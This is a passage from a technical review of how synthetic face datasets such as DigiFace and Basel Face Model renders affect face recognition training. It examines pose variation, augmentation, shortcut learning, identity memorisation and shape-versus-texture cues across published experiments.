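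Kortylewski and colleagues then continued training both networks on the real photographs of CASIA-WebFace. The network that had started with the full range of poses reached 0.958 on LFW, and the one that had started with the narrow range reached 0.931. A network trained on CASIA-WebFace alone had reached 0.941. On IJB-A the corresponding rates were 0.906, 0.827 and 0.868. Pre-training on nearly frontal renders gave worse results than no pre-training, although they reported observing no negative effects of pre-training with synthetic data. These are single figures without error bars, but a loss of four points on IJB-A is hard to dismiss. It also casts doubt on other datasets with a narrow range of poses. Basak and colleagues, for example, proposed one whose 100 virtual people turn their heads by at most 30 degrees, but did not test it on face recognition.

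In 2023 Bae and colleagues ran a similar comparison by selecting pictures from the part of DigiFace with 72 pictures per person. Each training set had 18 pictures of each of the same 10,000 people. The baseline used 18 random pictures. The other sets used the 18 with the smallest horizontal angles, the 18 with the smallest vertical angles, or 18 with the same outfit.

| Pictures chosen for each person | LFW | CFP-FP | CPLFW | AgeDB-30 | CALFW | Average |
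|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 94.23 | 82.04 | 75.18 | 76.43 | 77.22 | 81.02 |
| Smallest horizontal angles | 93.42 | 67.19 | 66.48 | 76.78 | 77.22 | 76.22 |
| Smallest vertical angles | 93.67 | 81.13 | 74.57 | 76.57 | 76.68 | 80.52 |
| One outfit only | 93.50 | 82.16 | 75.75 | 73.05 | 73.83 | 79.66 |

Choosing the smallest horizontal angles reduced their spread from 24.1 to 4.7 degrees. Accuracy on CFP-FP, which compares frontal with profile views, dropped from 82.04% to 67.19%, while accuracy on the age benchmarks hardly changed. Restricting vertical angles had far less effect, but they had varied less to begin with, so this removed only about 9 degrees of spread.

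The two experiments gave different results on LFW. Kortylewski and colleagues lost almost ten points by limiting yaw to 35 degrees, while Bae and colleagues lost less than one with a much tighter restriction. The small loss is easier to understand because LFW consists mostly of frontal faces. The larger loss may have occurred because Kortylewski and colleagues did not augment their images, so pose was one of the few things that changed the shape of a face in the picture. Bae and colleagues also stretched and warped their pictures during training. The networks, loss functions and faces differed too, so neither experiment can isolate the reason.

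### Which camera positions work best

In *PoseBias* (2023), Choithwani, Almeida and Egger used the Basel generator to study where a designer should put a camera if only one position were available. They tested 117 positions, with yaw from -60 to 60 degrees and pitch from -40 to 40 degrees, both in steps of 10. For each position, they rendered 1,000 synthetic people, with 100 training and 10 test pictures per person and some random variation around the chosen angle. They then trained a separate network for each position to identify the 1,000 people.

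Accuracy on the test pictures was usually between 80% and 95% near the frontal view and fell steeply towards the sides. With the camera level, it was about 40% at 60 degrees on either side, although both networks named around 90% of their training pictures correctly. The lowest accuracy, in one corner of the grid, was 13.1%. Accuracy was highest at slightly off-centre positions, with 94.5% at a yaw of -20 degrees compared with 85.5% for the frontal view. Choithwani and colleagues suggest that a slightly turned head gives more information about depth, and they cite older studies in which people recognised faces better from a three-quarter view.

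The measurements are too noisy to locate the best camera position. Choithwani and colleagues repeated the frontal experiment five times with new people and got an average accuracy of 88.96% with a standard deviation of 3.72, so the frontal figure of 85.5% may be low by chance. The noise seems to be larger elsewhere. At a yaw of 20 degrees, accuracy was 94.6% for a pitch of -20 degrees and 63.2% for a pitch of -10, and no plausible property of faces would explain such a large difference between neighbouring cameras.

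Choithwani and colleagues also trained one network on an even mixture of all poses. If unequal training data had caused the differences between poses, they should have disappeared, but this network also did much better near the frontal view. Choithwani and colleagues concluded that some views are inherently harder. However, the network had been pre-trained on real photographs, which are mostly frontal, and this may have favoured frontal views.

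The study does not show which poses a designer should put into a training set, because each position-specific network was tested on people it had been trained on, seen from the same angle as in training. A face recognition network has to compare people who were not in its training data, across different angles. Profile pictures are valuable for training it to do this, as the CFP-FP result shows, even though Choithwani and colleagues found the lowest accuracy on them.

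### Accessories and image augmentation

Keeping one outfit per person lowered accuracy from 76.43% to 73.05% on AgeDB-30 and from 77.22% to 73.83% on CALFW. It slightly raised accuracy on the pose benchmarks, by about eight of 7,000 pairs on CFP-FP, which may be chance, and about 34 of 6,000 on CPLFW. Bae and colleagues attribute the pattern to the smaller age gaps in the pose benchmarks, where the two photographs of a person are more likely to show the same hair.

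Their comparison does not isolate accessories, because whenever the program drew a new outfit, it also drew a new hair colour, density and thickness. The gain on the age benchmarks could come from greying and thinning hair, from the glasses and hats, or from both. Either way, the network trained on one outfit per person had extra cues that stayed constant for each person, and it did worse on average on real faces.

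Augmentation, which randomly alters a finished picture each time the network trains on it, had a much larger effect. Rendered pictures need it because they come from a perfect virtual camera, without blur, noise or compression. The changes to appearance include contrast, with a probability of 30%, brightness, with 15%, and hue and saturation, with 10% each. Ordinary blur, motion blur and JPEG compression each have a probability of 5%, and random noise has 3.5%. The program also warps every picture by randomly scaling, rotating and shifting it, then moving its four corners by different amounts.

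| Augmentation | CFP-FP | AgeDB-30 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.99 | 60.92 | 71.19 |
| Mild, as used for photographs | 76.41 | 67.17 | 75.83 |
| Appearance | 80.00 | 75.82 | 80.38 |
| Appearance and warping | 84.86 | 76.97 | 82.13 |

Without augmentation, the network's accuracy on AgeDB-30 was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Appearance changes brought most of the improvement there, and warping helped most on the pose benchmarks. Warping changes a face's proportions in the picture somewhat as a change of viewpoint would, though it cannot reveal the hidden side of the face.

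The average gain of 10.9 points is more than twice the loss from removing horizontal pose variation, and augmentation requires no new rendering. The comparison is rough because each figure depends on how much variation the remaining pictures contained. The program also draws new random augmentations in each of the 40 passes through the data. A person with five rendered pictures has only five lighting conditions and five backgrounds, but those pictures reach the network with different blur, colours and distortions in each pass.

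### When more variation stops helping

By 2025 most new experiments of this kind used generated faces. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested pose variation with a generative network trained on four million web photographs. The training set had 10,000 synthetic people with 50 pictures each. Replacing some of the mostly frontal pictures with profile views raised accuracy from 82.17% to 93.20% on CFP-FP and from 80.25% to 87.78% on CPLFW, but by only half a point on LFW. The similarity to the DigiFace result suggests that the value of pose variation does not depend on a particular renderer.

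Wu and colleagues compared whole datasets by measuring how much nine attributes, including yaw, brightness, expression and glasses, vary within each person's pictures. Overall, DigiFace and four generated datasets varied about as much as CASIA-WebFace, and DigiFace had the best coverage of facial expressions. The dataset with the most variation in an attribute generally did not give the best results on benchmarks for that attribute. For example, CASIA-WebFace had the second-smallest variation in yaw of the six datasets but gave the best accuracy on CFP-FP. These results do not contradict the controlled experiments, because the datasets differ in many other ways. But they do show that a lack of variation within each person's pictures cannot explain most of the remaining gap between synthetic and real training data.

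Wu and colleagues blame pictures that share a label but appear to show different people. This fault is common in generated datasets, where a large change of pose can alter the face. DigiFace largely avoids it, and its pictures of one person were about as consistent as those in CASIA-WebFace.

*Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (Mi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) objects more directly to independent draws, because real people differ in how they appear in photographs. A young person, for example, has more youthful pictures in a dataset than an old person does. The paper's generator, MorphFace, uses renderings of a morphable model to guide a generative network. Average accuracy was 82.60% when all of a person's pictures used the same rendering, 92.41% when new values were drawn from one distribution for everyone, and 93.32% when each person had their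 own distribution.

MorphFace does not separate identity from nuisance values as a renderer does, which complicates the last step's apparent support for tying the two together. The values that Mi and colleagues vary include face shape and texture, which belong to the identity code in a morphable model. When everyone shared one distribution, pictures of the same person also became less alike in identity, with an average cosine similarity of 0.33, against 0.45 with personal distributions. Keeping the face shape close to that person's reference picture accounted for 0.22 points of the improvement, by their measurement. The experiment therefore supports keeping a person's face recognisable more clearly than it supports giving each person a typical pose or lighting. A renderer already keeps the shape fixed, and nobody has run the same comparison on rendered faces while varying only pose, lighting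 and expression.

### What the renderers leave out

The Basel generator produces bare faces, without beards, glasses or other coverings. Kortylewski and colleagues add that it cannot reproduce fine skin detail and wrinkles, and they suspect that these omissions explain much of the difference between networks trained on its images and networks trained on photographs. DigiFace fills many of the gaps but has no jewellery or tattoos. A network trained only on DigiFace therefore has no examples from which to learn to ignore earrings, which people change, or to use tattoos, which normally stay on the skin and can help identify someone.

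Ageing is probably the most damaging omission. With the same 100-layer network, training on DigiFace instead of 5.8 million photographs lowered accuracy by about 17 points on AgeDB-30 and 9 on CFP-FP. Bae and colleagues expected the larger loss on the age benchmark. However, augmentation raised AgeDB-30 accuracy by 16 points without making anyone look older, so much of the original difficulty also came from the clean look of the renders. The generative network of Wu and colleagues reached 91.45% on AgeDB-30 even with mostly frontal pictures, but it had been trained on web photographs of people of many ages, the kind of data that rendered faces are supposed to replace.

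## How memorising identity-specific cues becomes a shortcut

Varying the pose, lighting and background between pictures of the same synthetic person stops a network from identifying that person by those features, but the skin texture and the rest of the identity code stay the same. A network needs some constant features to recognise anyone. The risk is that it will rely on features that distinguish the synthetic people it was trained on but work poorly for real people.

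### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as real-world use. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict the diagnosis from how common pneumonia was there.

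In one experiment, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes swapped corners. It had learned to classify the shapes by position instead of appearance. Both rules fit every training picture, so the training data did not indicate which one the designers intended.

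A shortcut works on the training pictures and on new pictures of the same kind, and fails only when conditions change, whereas an overfitted rule already fails on the new pictures. In face recognition, new pictures of the training people are the same kind of data, and conditions change when the pictures show new people. A test on the training people, like the one Choithwani and colleagues used to compare camera positions, can therefore miss a shortcut.

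### Four problems with similar names

A network can overfit by tying a label to the details of one picture, which does not help it recognise the same person in other pictures. DigiFace's random augmentation makes this kind of memorisation difficult.

A network memorises identities when it learns to recognise the people in its training set by their particular cues without learning to compare people it has never seen. This works on any new picture of the people in the training set, so it is a shortcut in the sense that Geirhos and colleagues describe. Memorisation is a matter of degree, since a network can compare strangers fairly well and still do better on the people it trained on.

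A nuisance factor that correlates with identity, such as the glasses that some DigiFace people wear in every picture, can have the same effect. A designer can vary the glasses from picture to picture, but skin texture is harder to change because it is part of the identity code. Under the dataset's definition of identity, a new texture would make a different person.

*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) examines identity leakage, a separate privacy problem in which a generator reproduces real people from its training photographs.

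### Signs of memorisation in trained networks

Networks trained on photographs perform differently on people they were trained on. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) used MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, to test a network trained on WebFace42M. They estimated that 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 were also in WebFace42M. When they removed those people and duplicate labels from the test, the share of mated pairs that the network missed rose from 0.46% to 1.65% at a false accept rate of one in 10,000, and from 1.38% to 19.14% at one in a million. Twenty random subsets of the same size gave between 1.24% and 1.87% at the stricter rate, so the test's smaller size does not explain the increase.

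The network scored pairs of different people differently depending on whether they had been in the training data, and almost all of that difference came from lookalikes. The median similarity was close to zero for both groups, but the score that only one pair in a million exceeded was 0.31 for people seen in training and 0.53 for the others. The network had learned to separate the lookalikes in its training set, but much of that ability did not carry over to new ones.

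The comparison has weaknesses. Some photographs may appear in both collections, so the network could have memorised images as well as people. The people who remained in the test may also have had poorer photographs or more label errors, which a random subset cannot control for.

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, avoided the second problem by changing the training set and keeping the test the same. For each of six training losses, they compared removing the 2,195 labels in MS1MV2 (another version of MS-Celeb-1M) that belonged to people in LFW with removing the same number of other labels. After they merged duplicate labels, keeping the LFW people in the training set raised average accuracy on LFW, CPLFW and CALFW by only 0.01 to 0.13 points. This is compatible with the much larger effect that Dai and colleagues found, because ordinary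 accuracy depends little on the rare lookalikes that determine the strictest thresholds.

The number of people in the training set also matters. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 networks on parts of one photograph collection, measured how tightly each person's embeddings clustered, and used these measurements to tell people in the training set from people held out. This became steadily harder as the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 people, and the number of people mattered far more than network size or the choice between three margin-based losses.

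The evidence is less direct for synthetic people. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Have I Seen You?*, trained eleven networks, each on a different synthetic dataset. They correctly identified every network's training set by comparing how well the network separated the people in each dataset. However, they did not keep anyone in those datasets out of training, so the networks may only have adapted to the look of the pictures. Öztürk and Marcel found that comparing people used in training with people from a different kind of dataset exaggerates the signs of memorisation.

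### The argument and its objections

The concern about rendered faces goes further than this, because a synthetic person can have constant features that no real person has. The argument has four premises:

1. Each synthetic person has features that never change between renders.
2. Some of these features are less constant or less distinctive in real people.
3. The training loss falls whenever the network uses a feature that separates the training people.
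4. Networks tend to use the feature that is easiest to learn.

If all four hold, accuracy on the training people can rise without a matching gain in the ability to compare new ones.

A synthetic person's identity code is constant by design, so each mole in a DigiFace texture stays in the same place. The pixels can still vary between images. Bae and colleagues point out that the surroundings greatly affect how skin looks, and that low resolution and augmentation limit what the network can see. In a face crop 112 pixels wide, a pixel covers roughly one to two millimetres of skin, so pores disappear while larger moles, overall skin tone and the outline of a beard can remain. Real people also have constant features, such as the shape of their bones, and recognition depends on them. Constant features are therefore harmful only if the network relies on ones that are less dependable in real people.

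Some features are less dependable in real people than in rendered faces. Real skin tans, ages and develops spots. A beard style may single someone out in a dataset even though millions of real men wear it. Many of these features are still useful, since a mole can last for decades. They become a problem if training on rendered faces gives them more weight than they deserve in photographs.

A network trained on photographs does not recognise faces by skin texture alone. Banerjee, Scheirer and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance*, rendered the same facial textures on different head shapes and used such a network to compare the pictures. The network matched these pictures less well than pictures that shared both texture and shape, especially when the heads were turned.

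They also trained networks on renders that reversed DigiFace's rule, so that texture defined the person and head shape could vary. The networks had already been trained on photographs. Further training on photographs alone gave a true accept rate of 0.925 on IJB-B, at a false accept rate of 1%. Adding an equal number of renders raised it to 0.937, while using only renders gave 0.835. Teaching the networks that texture defines identity evidently did little harm when the training data also included photographs. The lower result with renders alone could come from the emphasis on texture, but also from the renders' artificial look.

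Geirhos and colleagues explain that a network trained to tell categories apart can use any feature that reliably separates them in its dataset, whether or not people would consider that feature part of a category's definition. They add that the usual classification loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. Yet the same kind of loss has produced networks that recognise strangers very well after training on photographs. One possible explanation is that, with enough people to separate, measuring faces in general is more efficient than storing a separate cue for each person. Öztürk and Marcel's findings fit this explanation.

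ArcFace's margin also means that a feature that only just separates the identities is no longer enough. This could push the network to learn more features, but it could also meet the margin by responding more strongly to the same one, so the loss allows a shortcut but does not make one inevitable.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that when several cues in the training data predicted the label equally well, networks consistently relied on some more than others, such as colour over orientation. When the labels on face photographs matched both ethnicity and age, networks tended to use ethnicity rather than age. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that a network can use the less reliable of two cues if it is easier to detect, for example because it covers more pixels.

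These experiments do not compare skin texture with head shape, so they do not show which is easier to learn. Skin tone covers most of the picture and is probably easy to detect. An exact pattern of moles may be harder to learn than the width of a jaw.

More data could also change what the network learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network moves from simple shortcuts to more complex features once it has enough data for the complex features' better predictions to justify their added complexity. By the same reasoning, more data can also lead it to learn a complex but unreliable cue. Geirhos and colleagues, however, say that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear when a dataset grows.

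Adding a hundred more rendered images of the same person leaves the link between that person's texture and label intact, and may help the network learn the texture in more detail. The designer can weaken the link by adding another person with the same texture.

An easy cue does the most damage if it stops the network from learning better ones. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes how this can happen. A misleading cue works for most examples, the network memorises the exceptions, and the training loss reaches zero before the network has learned more useful patterns. The paper also notes that memorisation can help a network generalise in some cases, or even be necessary. The four premises therefore show how a network could fail on new people, but not how often this happens.

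A network could also misuse skin texture in two ways. It could learn that a mole under the left eye identifies person 417, which would not help it recognise anyone else, real or rendered. Or it could learn to compare textures in general, which would work on new rendered people but fail on real people whose skin changes between photographs. Both are shortcuts, but only the first is identity memorisation. Testing on rendered people outside the training data would help to distinguish the two.

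### How much a texture reveals

DigiFace's skin textures show why a constant feature need not identify anyone. The amount of information needed to name one of $N$ equally likely people is $\log_2 N$ bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes if each answer halves the remaining candidates. DigiFace has 110,000 people and 208 textures, so

$$\log_2 110{,}000\approx 16.7,\qquad \log_2 208\approx 7.7,\qquad \frac{110{,}000}{208}\approx 529 .$$

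Even a network that read the texture perfectly would get at most 7.7 of the 16.7 bits it needs to identify a person. On average, about 529 people share each texture, so the network has to tell them apart by something else, such as the shape of the head. If every person had their own texture, the network could identify everyone from texture alone, without learning anything about shape.

A shared texture can still lower the loss. Under plain softmax without a margin, guessing evenly among 110,000 people gives a loss of $\ln 110{,}000\approx 11.6$. Guessing evenly among the 529 people with the right texture gives $\ln 529\approx 6.3$, which is 46% lower. Training therefore pushes the network to learn the textures, although texture alone cannot distinguish the people who share one.

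A combination of shared features can reveal much more about identity than any one of them. Suppose the catalogue had 100 equally common hair styles, assigned independently of the textures. Only about five people would share each combination of texture and hair style. With 529 styles, there would be about as many combinations as people, and about 37% of people would have a unique combination. Eye colour would narrow the choice further. In the part of DigiFace with one outfit per person, knowing whether someone wears make-up, glasses, headwear or face-wear adds up to 1.9 bits of information. A network could therefore identify many people from their combination of catalogue items, even though no single item identifies them.

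The Basel model draws each person's colour coefficients from a continuous distribution rather than choosing from a catalogue of textures, so no two people have exactly the same colouring. Colour alone could in principle identify all 10,000 people in the dataset that Kortylewski and colleagues rendered, but the changing light and limited resolution of the images make small differences hard to detect.

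### Flaws that every picture shares

Unrealistic features can't serve as identity cues if everyone has them. In *Frankenstein*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) made training pictures by cutting the eyes, nose or mouth out of one person's photograph and pasting them onto another's. Pictures made from the same two people with the same choice of parts counted as one "virtual subject". The method turned about 10,000 photographs into 1.5 million pictures and raised accuracy on LFW from 78.97% to 95.77%, despite visible seams around the pasted parts.

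Hu and colleagues argue that because all the synthetic faces had seams, the network did not learn to identify people by them. A feature that is the same in every picture does not help identify the person shown. Some pictures also had mismatched lighting, such as a bright mouth in a dark face. The mismatch varied between pictures of the same virtual subject, so Hu and colleagues expected it to teach the network to ignore lighting.

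Their argument holds for the presence of a seam but not fully for its position. The same parts came from the same parent in every picture of a virtual subject, so the seams stayed around the same features. Four parts can be pasted, so there are 15 possible layouts, which could supply up to 3.9 bits of information about identity. Their networks had 5,000 outputs, and identifying one of 5,000 people takes 12.3 bits, so the seams could have helped a little but could not have identified anyone on their own.

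The same distinction applies to rendered faces. The Basel generator gives everyone matte skin and no hair, and DigiFace pictures have no camera noise before augmentation. A network can't use these flaws to tell people apart, but they can lower its accuracy on photographs by making the training pictures look different from real ones.

A flaw shared by all the renders can also make an identity-specific cue easier to use. In a noise-free render, a faint mole is visible whenever the camera angle and lighting allow, while in a photograph blur or compression would often hide it. The DigiFace augmentations should therefore make such marks less reliable as cues during training. This may partly explain why the augmentations raised accuracy so much, but they also made the renders look more like photographs, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

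## Experiments that show what networks tie to an identity

Researchers can find out which features a network uses to recognise the people it was trained on by changing one feature at a time and testing whether the network still recognises each person. With a graphics program, they can turn a synthetic person's head or change the person's skin while keeping everything else the same. Several groups have run such tests on rendered faces, but most tested only people from the training set, which limits what the results can show about memorisation.

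### Missing poses

An early series of these tests appeared in *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017). Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues sampled 30 random people from the Basel Face Model and rendered each of them at yaw angles about 5.6 degrees apart, against 50 backgrounds. They trained the eight-layer AlexNet and the sixteen-layer VGG-16 from scratch to identify the person in each picture. The test pictures showed the same 30 people at every yaw angle from one profile to the other. In the pose tests, expression and lighting never changed.

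AlexNet classified 99.98% of the test pictures correctly when the training pictures covered all the angles evenly. The researchers then removed some angles from everyone's training pictures and tested on the full range again.

| Yaw angles in the training pictures | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| From -45 to 45 degrees | 77.6% | 85.9% |
| From -90 to 0 degrees | 81.8% | 86.9% |
| Only -45 and 45 degrees | 51.8% | 70.5% |
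| Only -45, 0 and 45 degrees | 69.3% | 81.9% |

Both networks did well at the angles they had seen and much worse outside them. Kortylewski and colleagues concluded that the networks cannot recognise faces well from unfamiliar views, but overall accuracy was better than that implies. About half of the test pictures lie between -45 and 45 degrees. Even if both networks identified all of those correctly in the first test, AlexNet must also have identified about 55% of the others and VGG-16 about 72%, compared with 3% by guessing.

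VGG-16 was also better at recognising faces at angles between those used in training. When trained on only the two half-turned views, it recognised frontal faces more than twice as often as AlexNet. Once the training pictures included frontal views, it recognised every face between -45 and 45 degrees, while AlexNet still made many mistakes between the three training angles. VGG-16 needed fewer views of each person even though it has many more parameters and therefore more capacity to memorise.

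The networks handled new lighting far better. After training on frontal faces lit from one side only, AlexNet identified 95.6% of the pictures correctly across all light directions and VGG-16 identified 93.7%. The renderer casts no shadows, which probably made this easier. However, AlexNet also handled new light directions well when Kortylewski and colleagues trained it on photographs of 30 real people from Multi-PIE. When they repeated the test with three training angles on those photographs, both networks behaved much as they had on the renders.

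### People seen from only one side

The tests above all left out the same poses for every person. The most informative experiment in the series gave different poses to different people. Fifteen people appeared only at yaw angles from -90 to 0 degrees, and the other fifteen only from 0 to 90. The training data covered the full range of poses, but each person's images covered only half of it.

Seeing one group from the right could help a network recognise the other group from that side if it learns how faces in general change as they turn, but not if it learns each person's appearance separately. Kortylewski and colleagues found that both networks did only slightly better on the unseen side than in the earlier test, where all 30 people had appeared from one side only. The paper plots this result as curves without giving totals.

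The result suggests that the networks learned each person separately and gained very little from pictures of other people. If this also holds for large training sets, a designer who wants to cover profile views would need to include them for every synthetic person, not just some.

Kortylewski and colleagues considered memorisation as a cause, suspecting that the networks had enough capacity to store the training pictures without learning anything more general. To test this, they retrained AlexNet with the penalty on large weights raised from 0.00001 to 0.01, close to the point where training failed. Results improved only slightly, so spare capacity is probably not the whole explanation, although a penalty on weights is a crude way to prevent memorisation.

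The experiment cannot rule out another explanation. In the training pictures, the visible side of the face narrowed the choice to half of the 30 people. That supplied one of the $\log_2 30\approx4.9$ bits needed to name a person, which breaks the rule that nuisance values should carry no information about identity. The network could learn to associate each side with only fifteen people, so a test picture of someone's unseen side pointed to the other fifteen. A network could give the wrong name even if it had learned how faces turn. The comparison test had no such false clue, because nobody's training pictures showed the other side.

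The experiment's scale and setup also limit the conclusion. Thirty random people may differ enough in skin colour alone for a network to tell them apart without learning how noses and cheekbones look from different angles. AlexNet and VGG-16 date from 2012 and 2014, so newer networks may behave differently. Both networks also classified faces among 30 known identities, whereas a face recognition system compares the embeddings of people who weren't in its training data.

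In the original paper, the researchers wrote that others would have to confirm their findings on much larger datasets. A 2019 version, *Analyzing and Reducing the Damage of Dataset Bias to Face Recognition*, states the conclusion more broadly: "Deep networks cannot disentangle face pose from facial identity." This is wrong as a general claim, because the best networks now match frontal and profile photographs of strangers almost perfectly. They could not do so if everything they learned about pose applied only to the people in their training data.

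### Tests with written characters, cars and aeroplanes

A later experiment avoids the false clue. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained networks to read 49 handwritten Japanese characters. Each picture was rotated by a random angle, so the angle gave almost no information about which character it showed. The most common character had 4,828 training pictures and the rarest had five.

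After training, the researchers rotated new test pictures and measured how much the network's predictions changed. Their measure is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is a picture, $x'$ is the same picture after another random rotation, and $\hat P$ gives the probabilities that the network assigns to the 49 characters. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, so the result is zero if rotation makes no difference. It was low for common characters and rose steadily as they became rarer. The networks had learned to ignore rotation for the characters they had often seen rotated, and had carried little of this over to the others.

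Showing the rare characters more often during training helped but did not remove the difference. The pattern also persisted when every character had the same number of original pictures and only the number of rotated copies varied. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute it mainly to how many rotations of each character the network was trained on. If faces behave in the same way, a network learns less about pose and light from a DigiFace person with five pictures than from one with 72, even when pictures of thousands of other people include the missing views. However, the character networks had fewer than 8,000 training pictures in total and, like AlexNet and VGG-16, only had to assign pictures to classes included in their training.

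Transfer also depends on how the training data combine people with poses, or in this case cars with viewpoints. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) rendered five car models from five ranges of viewpoint. They kept five of the 25 combinations out of training, so that each car and each viewpoint appeared in exactly one held-out combination. They trained networks on increasing numbers of the other combinations, with the total number of pictures fixed. With more combinations, the networks became much better at recognising the held-out ones and somewhat worse on the familiar ones. Photographs of toy vehicles gave the same result.

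This makes the left-right test look like an especially hard case, since each person appeared in only half of the poses, all from one side. It is still unclear why transfer failed there, because adding combinations of car and viewpoint gives a network more chances to learn how cars turn and also weakens the link between a viewpoint and particular cars.

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) ran the closest modern counterpart to the left-right test in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*. They trained networks to name 50 similar objects, such as 50 aeroplanes, showing between 10 and 40 of them in every orientation and the rest in a narrow range. The more objects the networks saw in every orientation, the better they recognised the others in new orientations. This held for four kinds of network, including a vision transformer, so AlexNet's age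 cannot be the only reason for its poor transfer.

Most of the improvement was for orientations that look like a familiar picture rotated on the page, like a tilted photograph. Turning a head from one profile to the other is a rotation in depth, which hides one side of the face and reveals the other. The left-right test therefore required a kind of transfer that improved relatively little, even when most of the objects appeared in full.

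### Shape against texture

These tests concern pose, which should not affect identity. The argument about shortcuts also concerns features within the identity code, especially the balance between head shape and skin texture. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) tested that balance on rendered people in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*. They built 2,000 identities from a face model based on 872 scans and rendered 26 million pictures with different poses, lights, ages and expressions. A ten-layer network trained on 60% of the pictures named the people in the rest with more than 99.9% accuracy.

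The researchers then took two of the 2,000 people and added random noise to their shape coefficients or to their texture coefficients, making 10,000 altered versions of each kind. The noise was 0.8 times as large as the person's own coefficients. The network still recognised every face with an altered shape, but altering the texture lowered its accuracy by about 55%. Even when the shape noise was five times as large as the person's own coefficients, which produced grotesque heads, the network identified the face as the original person in 97% of cases for one person and 94% for the other. Human observers, by contrast, tend to see a slightly different person when the shape changes and the same person when the texture does.

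This result is the most direct evidence that a network trained on rendered people can tie identity to skin. The network's 99.9% accuracy on new pictures of the people it was trained on did not reveal that it would accept a grossly distorted head.

Several features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. The heads turned by no more than 30 degrees, so much of their shape stayed hidden. Seven expressions deformed each face but presumably did not change its skin colour, so texture was the more consistent cue in training. The network also had to choose one of the 2,000 training people for each image, and a distorted head with the right skin may have been closest to its original even if the resemblance was weak. Each person also had their own texture, unlike the people in DigiFace.

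Xu and colleagues found a link between the pose experiments and the network's internal responses. In the layer just before the output, the response to a face's texture stayed much the same as the head turned, but the response to its shape changed. The network had learned to recognise texture from different angles better than shape, at least for the two people they examined.

The training objective also affects how much information about face shape can be recovered from an embedding. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on about three million renders from the same kind of face model. They used a linear formula to estimate the 3D shape of new faces from each network's embedding. The errors were largest for the network trained with the triplet loss, smaller for two networks trained to classify identities,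 and smallest for two autoencoders, which learn to redraw a face from its embedding.

Shape information could still have been present in a form that a linear formula cannot recover. A simple statistical compression of the pixels also scored about as well as the autoencoders, so a good score does not require much understanding of faces. But when 14 people in the same study rated how much random faces resembled four of their colleagues, the shape coefficients predicted their ratings and the texture coefficients did not.

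A shape-swapping test by Banerjee and colleagues suggests that networks trained on photographs use shape more. They rendered each of 1,000 synthetic textures on three heads, at four angles from frontal to full profile, and repeated this with two more sets of 1,000. Changing the head lowered accuracy, but less so with a second renderer, which makes the jawlines more alike. These results, too, appear as curves without a table of values.

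The researchers also compared the network's similarity scores between each original texture and its renders on heads that fitted it well or badly. For Asian women, the average similarity was higher on well-fitting heads (0.627) than on badly fitting ones (0.592), as expected, but for white men it was lower (0.571 against 0.597). This comparison is weak evidence about shape in general, because all the heads came from people of the same gender and ethnic group as the face in the texture, so even the badly fitting ones were fairly similar.

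### Hair and background

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether including the area around the face helps in training. Their renders normally show only a mask of the face, with black pixels where the hair, neck and background should be. Each training set combined 111,276 photographs of 1,452 people with the same number of renders, either as bare masks or with the surroundings filled in. Networks trained with the filled-in renders did better on the IJB-B benchmark, whether the renders showed invented people or real ones.

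The paper gives exact rates only for the masks. Adding masked renders of real people to the photographs raised the true accept rate by 1.4 percentage points, to 0.939, slightly more than the gain from invented people reported earlier. The paper lists uncertainties of 0.04 to 0.14 for these rates but gives no unit. If they are on the same scale as the rates, gains of this size could easily be noise.

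Hair and background helped, but the experiment does not test DigiFace's fixed hair styles. For the invented people, a generative network filled in the surroundings of each picture based on the visible face, and nothing in the method required a person's hair to stay the same across pictures. The complete pictures may have helped simply because they look more like photographs.

### Measuring memorisation directly

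All these experiments leave open whether a network does better on the people it was trained on than on equally realistic people it has never seen. A morphable model makes this easy to test, because it can supply both. Let $A_{\text{train}}$ be the accuracy on new renders of the training people, $A_{\text{held-out}}$ the accuracy on renders of other people from the same model, and $A_{\text{real}}$ the accuracy on photographs. Then

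$$A_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{real}}=(A_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{held-out}})+(A_{\text{held-out}}-A_{\text{real}}).$$

The first difference on the right measures identity memorisation. The second covers everything that separates rendered people from real ones, including how the images look and any cue that works for all synthetic people but not in photographs.

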